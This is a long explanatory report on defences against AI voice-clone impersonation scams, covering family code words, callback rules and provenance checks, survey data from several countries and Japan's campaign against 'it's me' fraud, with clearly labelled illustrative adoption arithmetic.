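# Getting a whole population to verify who is calling: public adoption of defences against AI impersonation

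## The defences against AI impersonation and what adopting them takes

AI impersonation is the use of AI-made voice, video, images or text to pass as a particular person or institution. Its most familiar form is the voice clone, synthetic speech that a computer builds from a recording of someone to sound like them. People have always recognised callers they know by voice, and a good clone makes that unsafe. The usual advice is instead to agree a secret code word with relatives, hang up and ring back on a number already known to be right, or check the recorded origin of a picture, video or call. None of these defences helps unless it is in place before the fraudster rings. How well they protect a country therefore depends on how many people adopt them and whether those people still use them when frightened.

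Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May 2026. She described it in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for the US Senate Aging Committee's July hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). A man said he had her daughter, and then Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man said the daughter had witnessed a drug deal and that a Mexican cartel wanted $20,000 for her. He warned Del Mastro that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch, so she kept the phone connected when she left the house. He kept her on the line for five and a half hours.

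In that time she sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart, then locked her keys in the car. Her husband came to fetch her, and the caller went after the money in his bank accounts too. She sent another $500 from a Walgreens, and her husband sent $1,700 and later $1,200, for a total of $5,400. About four hours in, Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice again, saying a few sad words. Finally the man said he had released the daughter at a store entrance and told Del Mastro to call her. She did, and her daughter answered from work.

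Nobody rang the daughter until the money had gone and the caller himself had suggested it. That call exposed the scam at once. "I didn't question it at all," Del Mastro told Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, the first news report of the case. Her recognising the voice suggests that it was a clone, but a sobbing stranger might also pass for a daughter over the telephone, and Martinez police were still investigating when Quigley wrote. The distinction made no difference to the family, and the same defences would have worked in either case.

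### How voice cloning works

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) outlines the two main parts of a voice-cloning system. The encoder is a neural network that reduces a recording to a set of numbers that capture what stays the same in a voice whatever the speaker says, including tone, accent, cadence and even breathing. The decoder combines those numbers with a new text, or with a recording of another person, to produce speech in the target's voice, saying words the target never said. A short sample is enough because the networks have already learned general patterns of speech from many other speakers, so the sample only has to supply what is distinctive about the target's voice.

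Most news stories put the amount of audio needed to clone a voice at three seconds, a figure from tests by the security company McAfee. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, repeats it, with McAfee's result that a clip of that length gave an 85% match to the original speaker. McAfee sells protection against fraud, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure, and a match score doesn't measure the share of listeners who would believe the clone. The risk doesn't depend on the three-second figure, though, because many people have posted minutes of themselves talking on Instagram or TikTok.

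Voice-cloning tools are easy to get. Arshad also describes a March 2025 assessment of six popular cloning products by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. Four of them let researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. The user just ticked a box asserting the legal right to clone the voice. One of the four, ElevenLabs, offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. In January 2024, a magician used it to fake President Biden's voice for a fee of $150, and a political consultant sent the recording to an estimated tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire.

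### What listeners can and cannot hear

The most careful listening experiment so far starts from that robocall. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) took recordings of 220 American speakers and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from only two short recordings. They then ran two tests on separate groups, with 604 listeners in all.

The 304 listeners in the first group heard pairs of clips with different words in each and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same person" in about 80% of cases. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners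 were not simply answering "same person" to every pair.

The second group, of 300, heard two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They got 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones right, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Barrington and colleagues list earlier studies with accuracies between 70% and 80%, none of which used the best commercial tools of their day. The designs differ too much to show a clear trend, though one would expect accuracy to be lower with better cloning tools.

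The listeners probably had an advantage over Del Mastro because they were sitting at a computer with nothing to do but judge voices, whereas she was at breakfast and then terrified. They were probably also at a disadvantage because they didn't know the speakers, and a mother knows her daughter's voice far better than a paid volunteer knows a voice from a five-second clip. The experiment doesn't show how much that familiarity helps. It may do harm, since Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people become less wary when a voice resembles one they know.

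Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% on scripted speech and 77% on unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to draw them into conversation. This is reasonable advice against a robocall, but Del Mastro could not have done it with the supposed daughter, who spoke only in snatches while a man did the rest of the talking.

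In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in phone scams. They wrote four scripts (a bank fraud, a tax fraud, a lottery win and a game-show prize) and had both AI voices and human speakers deliver each one, once calmly and once urgently, which produced 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two people labelled the clips as AI or human and were right 37.5% of the time.

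Picking answers at random would score 33%, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The paper's description of the result as worse than guessing is therefore unfair. The sample is also tiny, and the AI voices were stock ones from a commercial service, so the experiment did not test whether people can spot a clone of someone they know. A more robust finding is that listeners made mistakes in both directions. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human ones. Listeners took "um", pauses and audible breathing as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the "um"s into the scripts that the AI voices read. The nine listeners with cybersecurity training averaged 6.4 right answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

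*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another 2025 experiment, found that listeners leaned towards calling clones human, even though the clones were made with cheap tools and little data. A listener who catches six clones in ten does better than chance but still misses four, and cloning software is improving while human hearing is not. Teaching the public to listen for telltale signs is therefore a poor use of a campaign. A defence has to rely on something the impersonator lacks, however convincing the voice is.

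### Losses, and AI's unknown share of them

Impersonation scams were already a large business before voice cloning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Nearly one in three fraud reports it received were about these scams, over a million in all according to its testimony to Congress. People reported losing nearly $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to those posing as government. Some of the costliest cases begin with a fake security alert that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it.

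The FBI runs a separate complaints centre for internet crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion across all kinds of internet crime. Impersonation falls under more than one of the report's categories. People posing as the government took $798 million, and a further $3.0 billion was lost to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and redirects a payment.

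The same edition attributes 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI-related cases, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. It gives no comparable figures for the two previous years. Most of the losses, $632 million, were from investment scams, where AI may write the chat messages or fake a celebrity's endorsement. Reported losses to "distress" calls like Del Mastro's, which use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million.

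Nobody knows AI's share of impersonation losses to within a factor of five. In these numbers, a complaint counts as AI-related when the complainant reports some sign of AI, and the FBI notes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Some errors may go the other way, since a victim who has read about cloning may mistake a human impersonator for a clone. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found a much higher share: 12% of the scams people described involved AI or a deepfake. But the survey also relies on self-reports, from people who often had no means of telling.

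Estimates of total losses are about as uncertain. Gallup estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, roughly four times what people reported to the FTC. Winters (2026), the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, gave a higher estimate in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, for the same hearing as Del Mastro's. He put the true cost at 7 to 25 times the $21 billion that Americans reported. Even the bottom of that range, near $150 billion, is more than double Gallup's figure. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) gives reported losses of $351 million for the first half of the year and estimates that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported to the Centre. Scaling up the reported losses by that rate would be unreliable, because people who lose their savings are presumably more likely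 to report it than people who lose fifty dollars.

Despite the uncertainty, impersonation of relatives with cloned voices accounts for a small share of reported losses, while impersonation of banks, officials and colleagues accounts for most of them. Arshad describes the best-known corporate case, from 2024, in which a finance worker in Hong Kong at the engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker at first suspected phishing, but dropped the suspicion after seeing and hearing people they recognised.

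### Three defences and who has to act

A code word is a secret word or phrase, agreed in advance, that a caller must give to prove who they are. Recordings of a person's voice do not contain it, so a clone made from them cannot supply it. At least two people have to choose the word before anything is wrong, keep it private, and remember it, possibly for years. During the call, one of them must ask for it, and the other, if the emergency is real, must remember it however distressed they are. Del Mastro would have had to demand the word from a man who claimed to be holding her daughter. He would surely have had an excuse ready, and she would have had to treat the excuse as a wrong answer. A family's code word also does not protect against a caller who claims to be the bank.

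The callback rule is to end an unexpected call and ring the person or institution on a number already known to be theirs. Only the person receiving the call has to prepare anything, and the rule works as well for a call claiming to be from a bank or tax office as for one claiming to be from a daughter. The fraudster controls the voice and can often fake the displayed number, but does not control who answers when the victim dials the real one. Xavier notes more generally that checking through a second channel forces an attacker to take over two independent channels at once. For calls that claim to come from an institution, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises using contact details that you find yourself.

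The rule's weak point is that people have to hang up. If the caller says a child will die if the call ends, following the rule feels like risking the child's life. A second phone, or another person in the room who can make the call, lets them check without hanging up, which is one reason these callers are so anxious to know who else is there. The relative may also not answer, which will seem to confirm the caller's story.

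In a provenance check, a person or their software looks at a verifiable record of where a piece of media or a call came from. Individuals can do almost nothing alone, because they see the result only if every company involved does its part. Camera makers have to build in a way of signing pictures, platforms have to keep the signature attached when users upload them, telephone networks have to pass along verified information about who placed a call, and the handset has to show the result in a form people understand.

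Detection, unlike provenance, relies on software that guesses from the sound itself whether a voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues report that forensic programs beat human listeners on some characteristics, but that they mostly work on recordings after the event, and that screening live calls raises serious privacy problems. They also consider inaudible watermarks that cloning software would insert in everything it makes. These would help, but fraudsters will move to any cloning service that leaves them out.

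### The adoption steps

Between a good piece of advice and a protected person lie several steps, and people drop out at each. For a code word they are hearing of it, setting one up, remembering it, asking for it in the call, and acting on a wrong answer. The share of people whom the code word protects is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(protected) = P(hear) × P(set up, given hearing) × P(remember, given setting up) × P(ask, given remembering) × P(act, given asking)

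Each factor covers only the people who completed the previous step. The shares in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Share who get through it (invented) | Share of population left | Final result if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of code words | 0.8 | 80% | 9.5% |
| Set one up | 0.3 | 24% | 25.2% |
| Remember it | 0.7 | 16.8% | 10.8% |
| Ask for it in the call | 0.5 | 8.4% | 15.1% |
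| Act on a wrong answer | 0.9 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The code word protects only 7.6% of people, even though none of the individual shares is extremely low. The last column shows which improvements policy could most usefully target. If a campaign made every adult aware of code words, protection would rise from 7.6% to 9.5%. If everyone who has already heard of them agreed one, the 7.6% would more than triple. Campaigns mostly raise awareness, because that is what advertising does and what a survey can easily measure afterwards.

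Other measures can help with the remaining factors. Prompting families when they are already together or setting up a phone can raise the share who agree on a code word. Reminders and rehearsal can raise the share who remember it and think to ask for it. A question from the clerk at the money-transfer counter, or a delay before the payment leaves, helps with the last two steps by giving a frightened person a second chance to check. A callback rule takes almost no effort to set up, since nobody else has to agree to it, and nearly all the difficulty is in using it under pressure.

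Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a protection built into the phone or the network reaches 90% of people, that 95% of them leave it on, and that it stops 30% of the attacks on those who do. It would then stop about 26% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.3). That is more than three times as many as the code word stops, even though the protection fails against most attacks on its users, because people have to do so little to use it. If the two defences fail independently, together they would stop about 31% of attacks.

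Different policies affect different factors. A default, the setting that applies to people who do nothing, keeps the second factor high. A mandate on manufacturers or networks can raise the first by bringing the protection to people whose phones or carriers lack it, and a mandate that also removes the off switch raises the second to 1. In the example, removing the off switch adds just over one percentage point to the result. Doubling the share of attacks stopped, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the result from 26% to 51%, but that takes engineering, or a rule that gives some company a reason to pay for it, rather than a change of settings or advertising.

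Wide reach does not make up for weak protection. If the built-in tool stopped only one in twenty of the attacks on people who had it, it would stop 4.3% of all attacks, less than the code word does even after people drop out at each step. To match the code word in this example, the tool would have to stop about 9% of the attacks on people who had it. A weak default can also do harm if people trust it. Suppose a reassuring on-screen label made people less inclined to ask for the code word, so that only 20% of those who remembered it asked, instead of 50%. The label and the code word together would then stop 7.2% of attacks, slightly fewer than the code word alone stopped before the label was introduced.

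## Family code words: campaigns since 2023 and how many people have one

Campaigns for code words have focused almost entirely on the first of those steps, getting people to hear of the idea. The idea is older than voice cloning. Allison Parshall, an editor at Scientific American, had a family code word as a child to test anyone who came to collect her from elementary school. Her family now keeps it so that nobody can cheat her parents by pretending to be her. She is one of five editors who describe their arrangements in the magazine's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, and their accounts show where families get stuck.

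### Who has promoted them

In 2023, using a family code word against AI impersonation was still a specialist's habit. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family 'safe word' against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, a column from that October, described Dan Woods, a digital-security executive who had rehearsed a code word with his daughters and admitted to being "a little over the top". *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), a paper on how AI unsettles communication, listed "relational passwords" among the possible responses to impersonation. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg wrote in February 2024 that the practice was becoming common among AI researchers and was "simple and free", a remark quoted in Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there's a simple defense*. A few local authorities also promoted the idea early. *AI Voice Scams* (2024), a leaflet from the City of Bloomington,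 Minnesota, told residents to agree a "verbal family password" and hang up on anyone who didn't know it.

The first big campaign came from Starling, a British online bank, which launched Safe Phrases on 18 September 2024 in support of the Home Office's wider anti-fraud campaign, Stop! Think Fraud. According to Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024), the actor James Nesbitt had his voice cloned for the launch and was shocked at how accurate it was. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* advises people to pick a phrase that is simple but random, share it in person, and change it occasionally.

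On 3 December 2024 the FBI followed with a public notice on AI and financial fraud, which advised people to "Create a secret word or phrase with your family to verify their identity" (quoted in TNN Support's copy of the article that Kowatek reposted, 2024). A year later the bureau repeated the advice for a different scam. *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who text a ransom demand with a doctored photograph of the supposed hostage, sometimes set to disappear before the family can look closely. A text message has no voice to recognise, so the family would use the code word to test whether the sender really has the person. The notice also tells families to always try to reach their relative before they consider paying.

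The most theatrical campaign is *Human vs AI*, a web page from the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American organisation that teaches online safety. It opens with a quiz in which visitors hear three scam calls and try to pick out the only one with human voices on both sides. Most answers, right or wrong, bring up the same advice, to create a safe word. Visitors can then try We Need to Talk, a simulation from the non-profit CivAI in which they speak aloud to an AI that may cry or yell at them. Another tool turns a visitor's photograph into a fake arrest picture. Listeners are so bad at spotting cloned voices that the quiz can't teach them much about how to do it, but a wrong answer gives them a good reason to use a defence that doesn't rely on recognising a voice.

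None of the three organisations appears to have published an evaluation of whether its campaign changed what people do. Starling Bank surveyed the public just before launching its campaign but did not report how many people already had a phrase, so a later survey would have no baseline. The National Cybersecurity Alliance collects an email address from everyone who downloads its toolkit, and could email them six months later to ask whether they had agreed a word and still remembered it. This study would be cheap but limited, since people who download a toolkit are already keen.

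### What the surveys found

Outside Japan, which has campaigned against callers posing as relatives for about twenty years, only two surveys seem to have measured how many people have a code word. BNZ's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders' Online Behaviour*, a bank's press release, puts the share at 7% in New Zealand. RBC's *Fact or fiction?* (2026), from Canada's largest bank, puts it at 27% in Canada. Interac, the Canadian payments company, also asked about "family passwords" but reported only that most Canadians have none and that 13% had never heard of the practice.

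There seems to be no figure for how many people in the United States or Britain have a family code word. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), from AARP, the American association for older people, covers phone passcodes, antivirus software and how often people answer unknown callers, but its summary doesn't mention code words.

| Survey | Country and fieldwork | Sample | Finding on code words |
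|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank | UK, August 2024 | 3,010 adults | No share published; 46% did not know the scam existed |
| BNZ | New Zealand, September 2025 | 1,070 people, online panel | 7% have set up safe words |
| RBC | Canada, January 2026 | 1,540 adults, online panel | 27% agree that they have one |
| Interac | Canada, date not given | 1,500 adults | Most have none; 13% had never heard of the practice |
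| AARP | US, published 2026 | 1,696 adults | No figure in the summary |

In Starling Bank's survey, 46% had never heard of the scam, which was a fair reason to run an awareness campaign, since people have little cause to prepare for a scam they don't know about. The survey also found that 28% of adults thought someone had targeted them with a cloned voice in the past year, which is hard to believe. If none of the 46% gave that answer, more than half of the others did. Yet Starling states on its campaign page that its customers have not reported voice cloning as an issue. Respondents were probably counting every odd call they had received.

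In Canada, lack of awareness is no longer the main obstacle. If 87% of people have heard of family passwords, as the Interac survey implies, and 27% have one, as RBC found, then about 31% of those who have heard of them have one. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ. A campaign that reached the remaining 13% and persuaded them at the same rate would raise the share of people with a family password by four points.

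Worry doesn't seem to move people to act either. Within Canada, RBC found that the share with a code word ran from 16% in the Atlantic provinces to 35% in Quebec, with Alberta at 34% and the other regions at 23% or 24%. Quebec also had the smallest share of people saying they were more concerned about fraud than ever, at 64%, compared with 81% in the Atlantic provinces. The Atlantic sample may have been only about a hundred people, but the 19-point gap in code words between the two regions is too wide for chance alone. Some of it may come from translation, because the pollsters ran the survey in English and French.

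### Why 7% in one country and 27% in another

New Zealanders and Canadians probably differ less than these numbers suggest. BNZ presented having a code word (its 7%) as one of several changes people had made out of fear of AI, alongside checking links more carefully and posting less online. Someone whose family had kept a password since the 1990s might reasonably not have counted it. RBC asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I have a code word among family members to protect ourselves from impersonation scams". Strictly, that wording also excludes a word meant for collecting children from school, but a person who has one would be inclined to agree.

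Many families have such a word. *Set a family code word*, an advice page from the Canadian credit union CCCU, opens by asking readers whether they had one as children. Arminda Downey-Mavromatis, another of the Scientific American editors, revived the one she and her parents used when she was in middle and high school.

The format also matters, because the statement in the RBC poll was part of a long list that included several sensible precautions, and people who have just agreed that they check their statements and never share a PIN may go on agreeing. The two Canadian surveys suggest how much this can distort answers. In RBC's poll, 88% said they always use more than one way to authenticate themselves when possible. In the Interac survey, only about a third said they always or usually enable two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof besides the password, though Interac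 also reports that at least four in five have signed up for it. If wording can change answers about a familiar habit that much within one country, it can easily account for a 20-point gap between two countries.

The survey panels explain less of the gap between the two figures. Both banks used online panels, which miss people who are rarely online and may attract people who are more organised than average, but this would push both figures in the same direction. The four months between the surveys are too short for a fourfold rise.

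The lower figure is probably closer to the number of families who have prepared for voice cloning in particular, and the higher one to the number who have any kind of family password. Neither figure measures how many families have a code word that would work, because a respondent may say yes even if a relative has forgotten the word or never took it seriously. Asking two members of each family separately and comparing their answers would help check this, but none of these surveys included that step.

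### What prompts a family to agree one

Families with a code word often trace it to a story rather than to official advice. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people in the United States about proving their identity to government services. One woman said older people she knew had received fake emergency calls made with AI-generated voices, and a neighbour had lost $15,000. The woman's family then devised personal code words for distress calls, without help from any institution.

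A family code word suits people with visual impairments because it needs no screen or camera. Several of the people Oommen and Sharma interviewed depended on the telephone because they could use it without sighted help, so they have more to lose than most if a voice no longer proves identity. They find the usual alternatives, such as matching a selfie to an identity card, the hardest checks to complete.

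Other studies have also found older people who already had code words. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups about deepfake scams with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent-living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many said they had already agreed code words with their families. In *Enhancing Personalised Cybersecurity Guidance for Older Adults in Ireland* (2024), a few participants had a safe word with their children. Both findings come from small groups of volunteers talking in company, so they can't show how common the habit is.

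LaRubbio and colleagues propose building on this by teaching schoolchildren to start the conversation at home. That seems more promising than another poster because it brings the suggestion to a family rather than to an individual. Nobody appears to have tried it and measured the result.

### Agreeing on a word and remembering it

A person can't adopt a code word alone. Downey-Mavromatis quickly agreed on one with her parents, but her partner answered each suggestion with a scenario in which hostage-takers might say it by accident, and the couple still had no word when Scientific American published her account. Larger families choose between one shared word, which is easier to leak, and separate words for different relatives, which are harder to remember.

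The conversation may also be awkward, since it means asking parents to imagine being robbed by someone who sounds like their child. How often this puts people off is unknown. When Interac asked about fraud precautions in general, 57% of Canadians said that time held them back, 53% found precautions overwhelming, and one in five took no strong precautions because they didn't expect to become victims. Tanya Lewis, another of the editors, enjoyed the talk, which led her family to swap old jokes and memories.

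Forgetting is a more serious problem. Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor whose listening tests showed how easily voice clones pass as real, has a code word with his wife. He told Scientific American that couples should occasionally quiz each other on it, because a word they rarely use is easy to forget. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* similarly suggests that families make the test a regular game. Households that rarely hold fire drills are unlikely to practise a code word more often.

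Some of the official advice makes forgetting more likely. Starling Bank tells people to change the phrase occasionally, and every change has to reach every relative, preferably face to face. Promoters also disagree about where to keep a record. Starling allows paper but nothing digital, while the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts an encrypted password manager. For most families, forgetting the word is surely a greater danger than someone finding it, so a note in a kitchen drawer is worth the risk.

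### Leaks and coaxing

Lewis proposed a question that only her family could answer, but within minutes a relative typed the answer into the group text, and they had to find another question. Age UK, the British charity for older people, warns in *AI scams* against sharing a family's secret phrase by text or online for this reason.

A fraudster can also get the word by asking for it. He might ring the daughter in her mother's voice, demand the word as a test, then ring the mother and give it when she asks. The family is then worse off than with no code word, because the right answer makes a doubtful call convincing. Families can reduce the risk by agreeing that whoever receives an unexpected call asks for the word and never gives it, and by changing the word whenever someone has said it to a caller whose identity they could not confirm.

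Ben Guarino, who wrote the Scientific American article, uses a method that avoids the risk of a code word being forgotten or leaked. He and his brother linked their phones to the same one-time-password app, so both display the same six-digit number, which changes regularly. One brother asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?", the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This verifies both brothers, and the digits soon expire. The method works well for people who keep their phones with them, but it would fail with a relative who had lost his phone, and an impostor would also claim to have lost it.

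Personal questions are popular because they need no preparation. One woman in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups had a caller who addressed her as grandma and seemed hurt that she didn't know his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A better-informed caller could have given a name. The woman in Oommen and Sharma's interviews whose family devised code words gives false answers to the security questions on her accounts because she knows that the true ones appear in obituaries and public databases.

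### When a real relative fails the test

The effect of forgetting a code word depends on who forgets it. To catch an impostor, only the person answering the phone has to remember that a word exists and recognise it when they hear it. But a daughter who has just crashed her car may not remember a phrase she agreed two Christmases ago, and her family may take her for an impostor and refuse to help.

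Suppose half of all frightening calls for money in a relative's voice are fraudulent, every impostor fails the test, and real relatives fail it 30% of the time. Out of 100 calls, 50 impostors and 15 real relatives fail, so nearly a quarter of those who fail are real relatives. If only one call in ten were fraudulent, 10 impostors and 27 real relatives would fail, and the share would rise to nearly three-quarters. These invented numbers show that a wrong answer alone can't justify abandoning the caller.

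The Bloomington leaflet's instruction to "hang up!" is incomplete on its own, though the City of Bloomington also recommends contacting the relative directly. Starling Bank advises people to end the call, pay nothing and reach the person by another route. If a real relative gets the code word wrong, these steps delay them by a few minutes, which is tolerable in almost any emergency that money can solve.

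People may find it hard even to ask for a code word. In 2023 a caller deceived Jennifer DeStefano with a clone of her 15-year-old daughter's voice. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quoted by Scientific American, she wrote that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are. Arshad reports that Deborah Del Mastro's caller ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. In the Starling Bank survey, 8% of UK adults said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for in such a call, even if it seemed strange.

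LaRubbio and colleagues also point out that people use a code word only once a call seems suspicious, and a good voice clone doesn't raise suspicion. An expert interviewed by the BBC (2026) has a rule that avoids this problem. He wouldn't ask his wife for the password if she rang about milk, but he would if she said she had been in an accident and needed money transferred. The request for money triggers the question, so it doesn't matter how convincing the voice is. The rule also spares the relative some embarrassment, because the question is routine rather than an accusation.

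### People with nobody to agree a word with

Advice to agree on a code word with family is of little use to people who have outlived their relatives or fallen out with them. They are less exposed to scams that impersonate a relative, but a criminal can still pose as a friend, a caregiver or a bank. The National Cybersecurity Alliance also suggests code words for close friends, and for older people and their caregivers. These help people who have a friend or caregiver they can trust, but they don't prevent theft by a caregiver.

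That danger isn't rare. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analysed 13,082 Reddit posts about scams and exploitation of older people and classified 1,530 as exploitation by caregivers or relatives, about three times as many as involved impersonation of a family member. Isolated people miss out on relatives' help in spotting scams as well as on a password. Relatives were among those who spotted the scam in 74% of the posts, and banks or other institutions in only 2%. Younger relatives write many of these posts, so the figures exaggerate the family's role, but every defence that people described in the focus groups also relied on younger relatives to some extent. For people without such relatives, protection has to come from a bank, a telephone company or a service they can ring.

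### Is it the best defence?

A family safe word can't expose a caller posing as a bank official, and scammers posing as officials and businesses take far more money than those posing as relatives. The National Cybersecurity Alliance calls a safe word "your best defense against AI voice scams", which is wrong as a claim about impersonation in general. Of the posts in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, 483, or just under 4%, concerned impersonation of a family member. One would expect fewer posts about fake kidnappings, which are over in hours, than about romance scams, which can trouble a family for years, but the FBI's loss figures for distress calls are also tiny.

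Any estimate of how many people would ask for a code word under the pressure of a call from a cloned relative is a guess, because there appears to be no published trial in which researchers gave some families a code word, rang them months later with a staged emergency, and counted who asked for it. The closest evidence is from the focus groups, in which people said what they do but were not under pressure. A trial would be difficult to run ethically, since the call would have to frighten people to be a useful test. Volunteers could agree in advance to receive a simulated call at some point in the next year, and CivAI's simulation shows that the technology is ready.

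In the best-known cases, contact with the supposed victim ended the deception. DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip, Del Mastro finally rang her daughter at work, and in a case from the BBC article, the supposed victim's brother reached him at a football game just in time. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because newspapers are unlikely to report a call in which a grandmother asks for the code word and the caller hangs up.

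Promoters reply that a code word is free and that nobody has to choose between having one and calling back. Starling Bank says it takes a few minutes to set up, and nearly every organisation that recommends a code word also recommends calling back. Friends Against Scams, a British awareness scheme, tells people to hang up and ring a number they already have, and adds that a family code word agreed in advance is "better still". The promoters are mostly right, since a code word is most valuable when the relative doesn't answer or hanging up feels too dangerous.

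Promoters of code words overlook the demand they add on people's attention. More than half of Canadians already find fraud advice overwhelming, and a campaign that gets one request across has done well. A campaign for a whole population should ask people to call back, which requires no arrangement with anyone else and also exposes callers posing as banks. A code word is worth adding when a family is already together and someone is willing to bring it up, especially if they also agree to ask for it whenever a caller urgently requests money.

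## Japan's twenty-year campaign against "it's me" telephone fraud

For about twenty years, Japanese police have been asking households to check who is calling. The fraud they are trying to prevent, *ore ore sagi* or "it's me" fraud, requires only a telephone. A man rings an older person and says "it's me", and the victim supplies the name of the son or grandson they take him for. He might then say that he has spent his employer's money and must replace it today. Hokkaido police print the common excuses on a card for people to stick to their phones: a lost bag, a failed investment, a pregnant girlfriend, and a polyp in the throat, which presumably explains why the caller sounds strange. A caller with a voice clone could drop the polyp and keep the rest of the script, so Japan has the longest experience of any country with the defences that others now recommend against cloning.

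*なお続くオレオレ詐欺の巧妙さ* (Kitamura, 2023), a report from the research institute of the insurer Dai-ichi Life, presents results from a national survey of 2,083 people aged 60 and over in late 2020. In the survey, 4.4% said that someone posing as their child or grandchild had phoned them in the past year, as did 8.3% of those aged 85 to 89. Police recorded more than 4,000 cases in 2022, with losses of ¥12.9 billion.

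### What police ask households to do

The Hokkaido card has two halves. One goes on the older person's telephone and has spaces for relatives' numbers and a family code word, so that she doesn't have to remember the word. The other goes to the relative. The card also covers a common trick in which the "grandson" says his number has changed, so that anyone who rings the new number to check reaches the fraudster. The advice is to ring the old number.

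Police also ask people to leave the answering machine on when they are at home. The questionnaire for Saitama Prefecture's *特殊詐欺（サポート詐欺などを含む）被害防止に対する意識調査*, a survey of 2,502 residents, describes letting the machine take the call, listening to who it is and what they want, and then ringing back. This makes the callback rule much easier to follow, because people don't have to hang up on a sobbing caller who claims to be their grandson.

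In *特殊詐欺及びＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺に関する意識調査* (2026), Iwate police recommend security phones, which screen calls so that the owner never has to challenge anyone. The phones warn callers that they are being recorded, record the conversation automatically, and can refuse calls from withheld or unregistered numbers.

### How many people follow the advice

In September 2020, Osaka Prefecture surveyed 1,000 residents aged 60 and over about fraud. According to its *おおさかＱネット「特殊詐欺被害防止」に関するアンケート分析結果概要*, 93.5% knew of "it's me" fraud, but only 33.6% took any precaution against telephone fraud. The most common precaution was leaving the answering machine on at home, which 20.3% did. Only 8.8% had discussed precautions with their family. The questionnaire gave agreeing on a code word as an example of such a discussion, so probably fewer had one.

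The prefecture warns against treating these figures as representative of Osaka, because they are simple totals of answers from people who had signed up with a commercial internet panel. Six in ten respondents were men, whereas 84% of the "it's me" victims in a national police study were women.

The survey's other answers show that the 33.6% is also too low. When the prefecture asked people why they did not expect to become victims, 421 said they ignored unknown numbers or hung up on suspicious calls. Only 336 had said they took precautions, so at least 85 people were screening their calls without thinking of it as a precaution. Similarly, 149 people (14.9%) said they used a security phone, but only 45 listed it when asked about their precautions. The gap between knowing and acting is narrower than the headline figures suggest, though still wide.

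Saitama Prefecture avoided part of this problem by showing all respondents a list of precautions to tick. Only 27.9% said they did nothing in particular, and the share was similar among people aged 70 and over (25.1%). In a separate question, 30.2% said they always leave the answering machine on and don't pick up (about 41% of those with a landline). The prefecture introduced that question by explaining that the police recommend this, which may have led some people to say they do it when they don't.

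In Saitama, 2.1% of people had agreed a code word with their family for telephone calls. Bank surveys with different wording found 7% in New Zealand and 27% in Canada. In the Saitama survey, 34.5% ticked the answering machine, which one person can switch on in a minute without agreeing anything with relatives or remembering it later.

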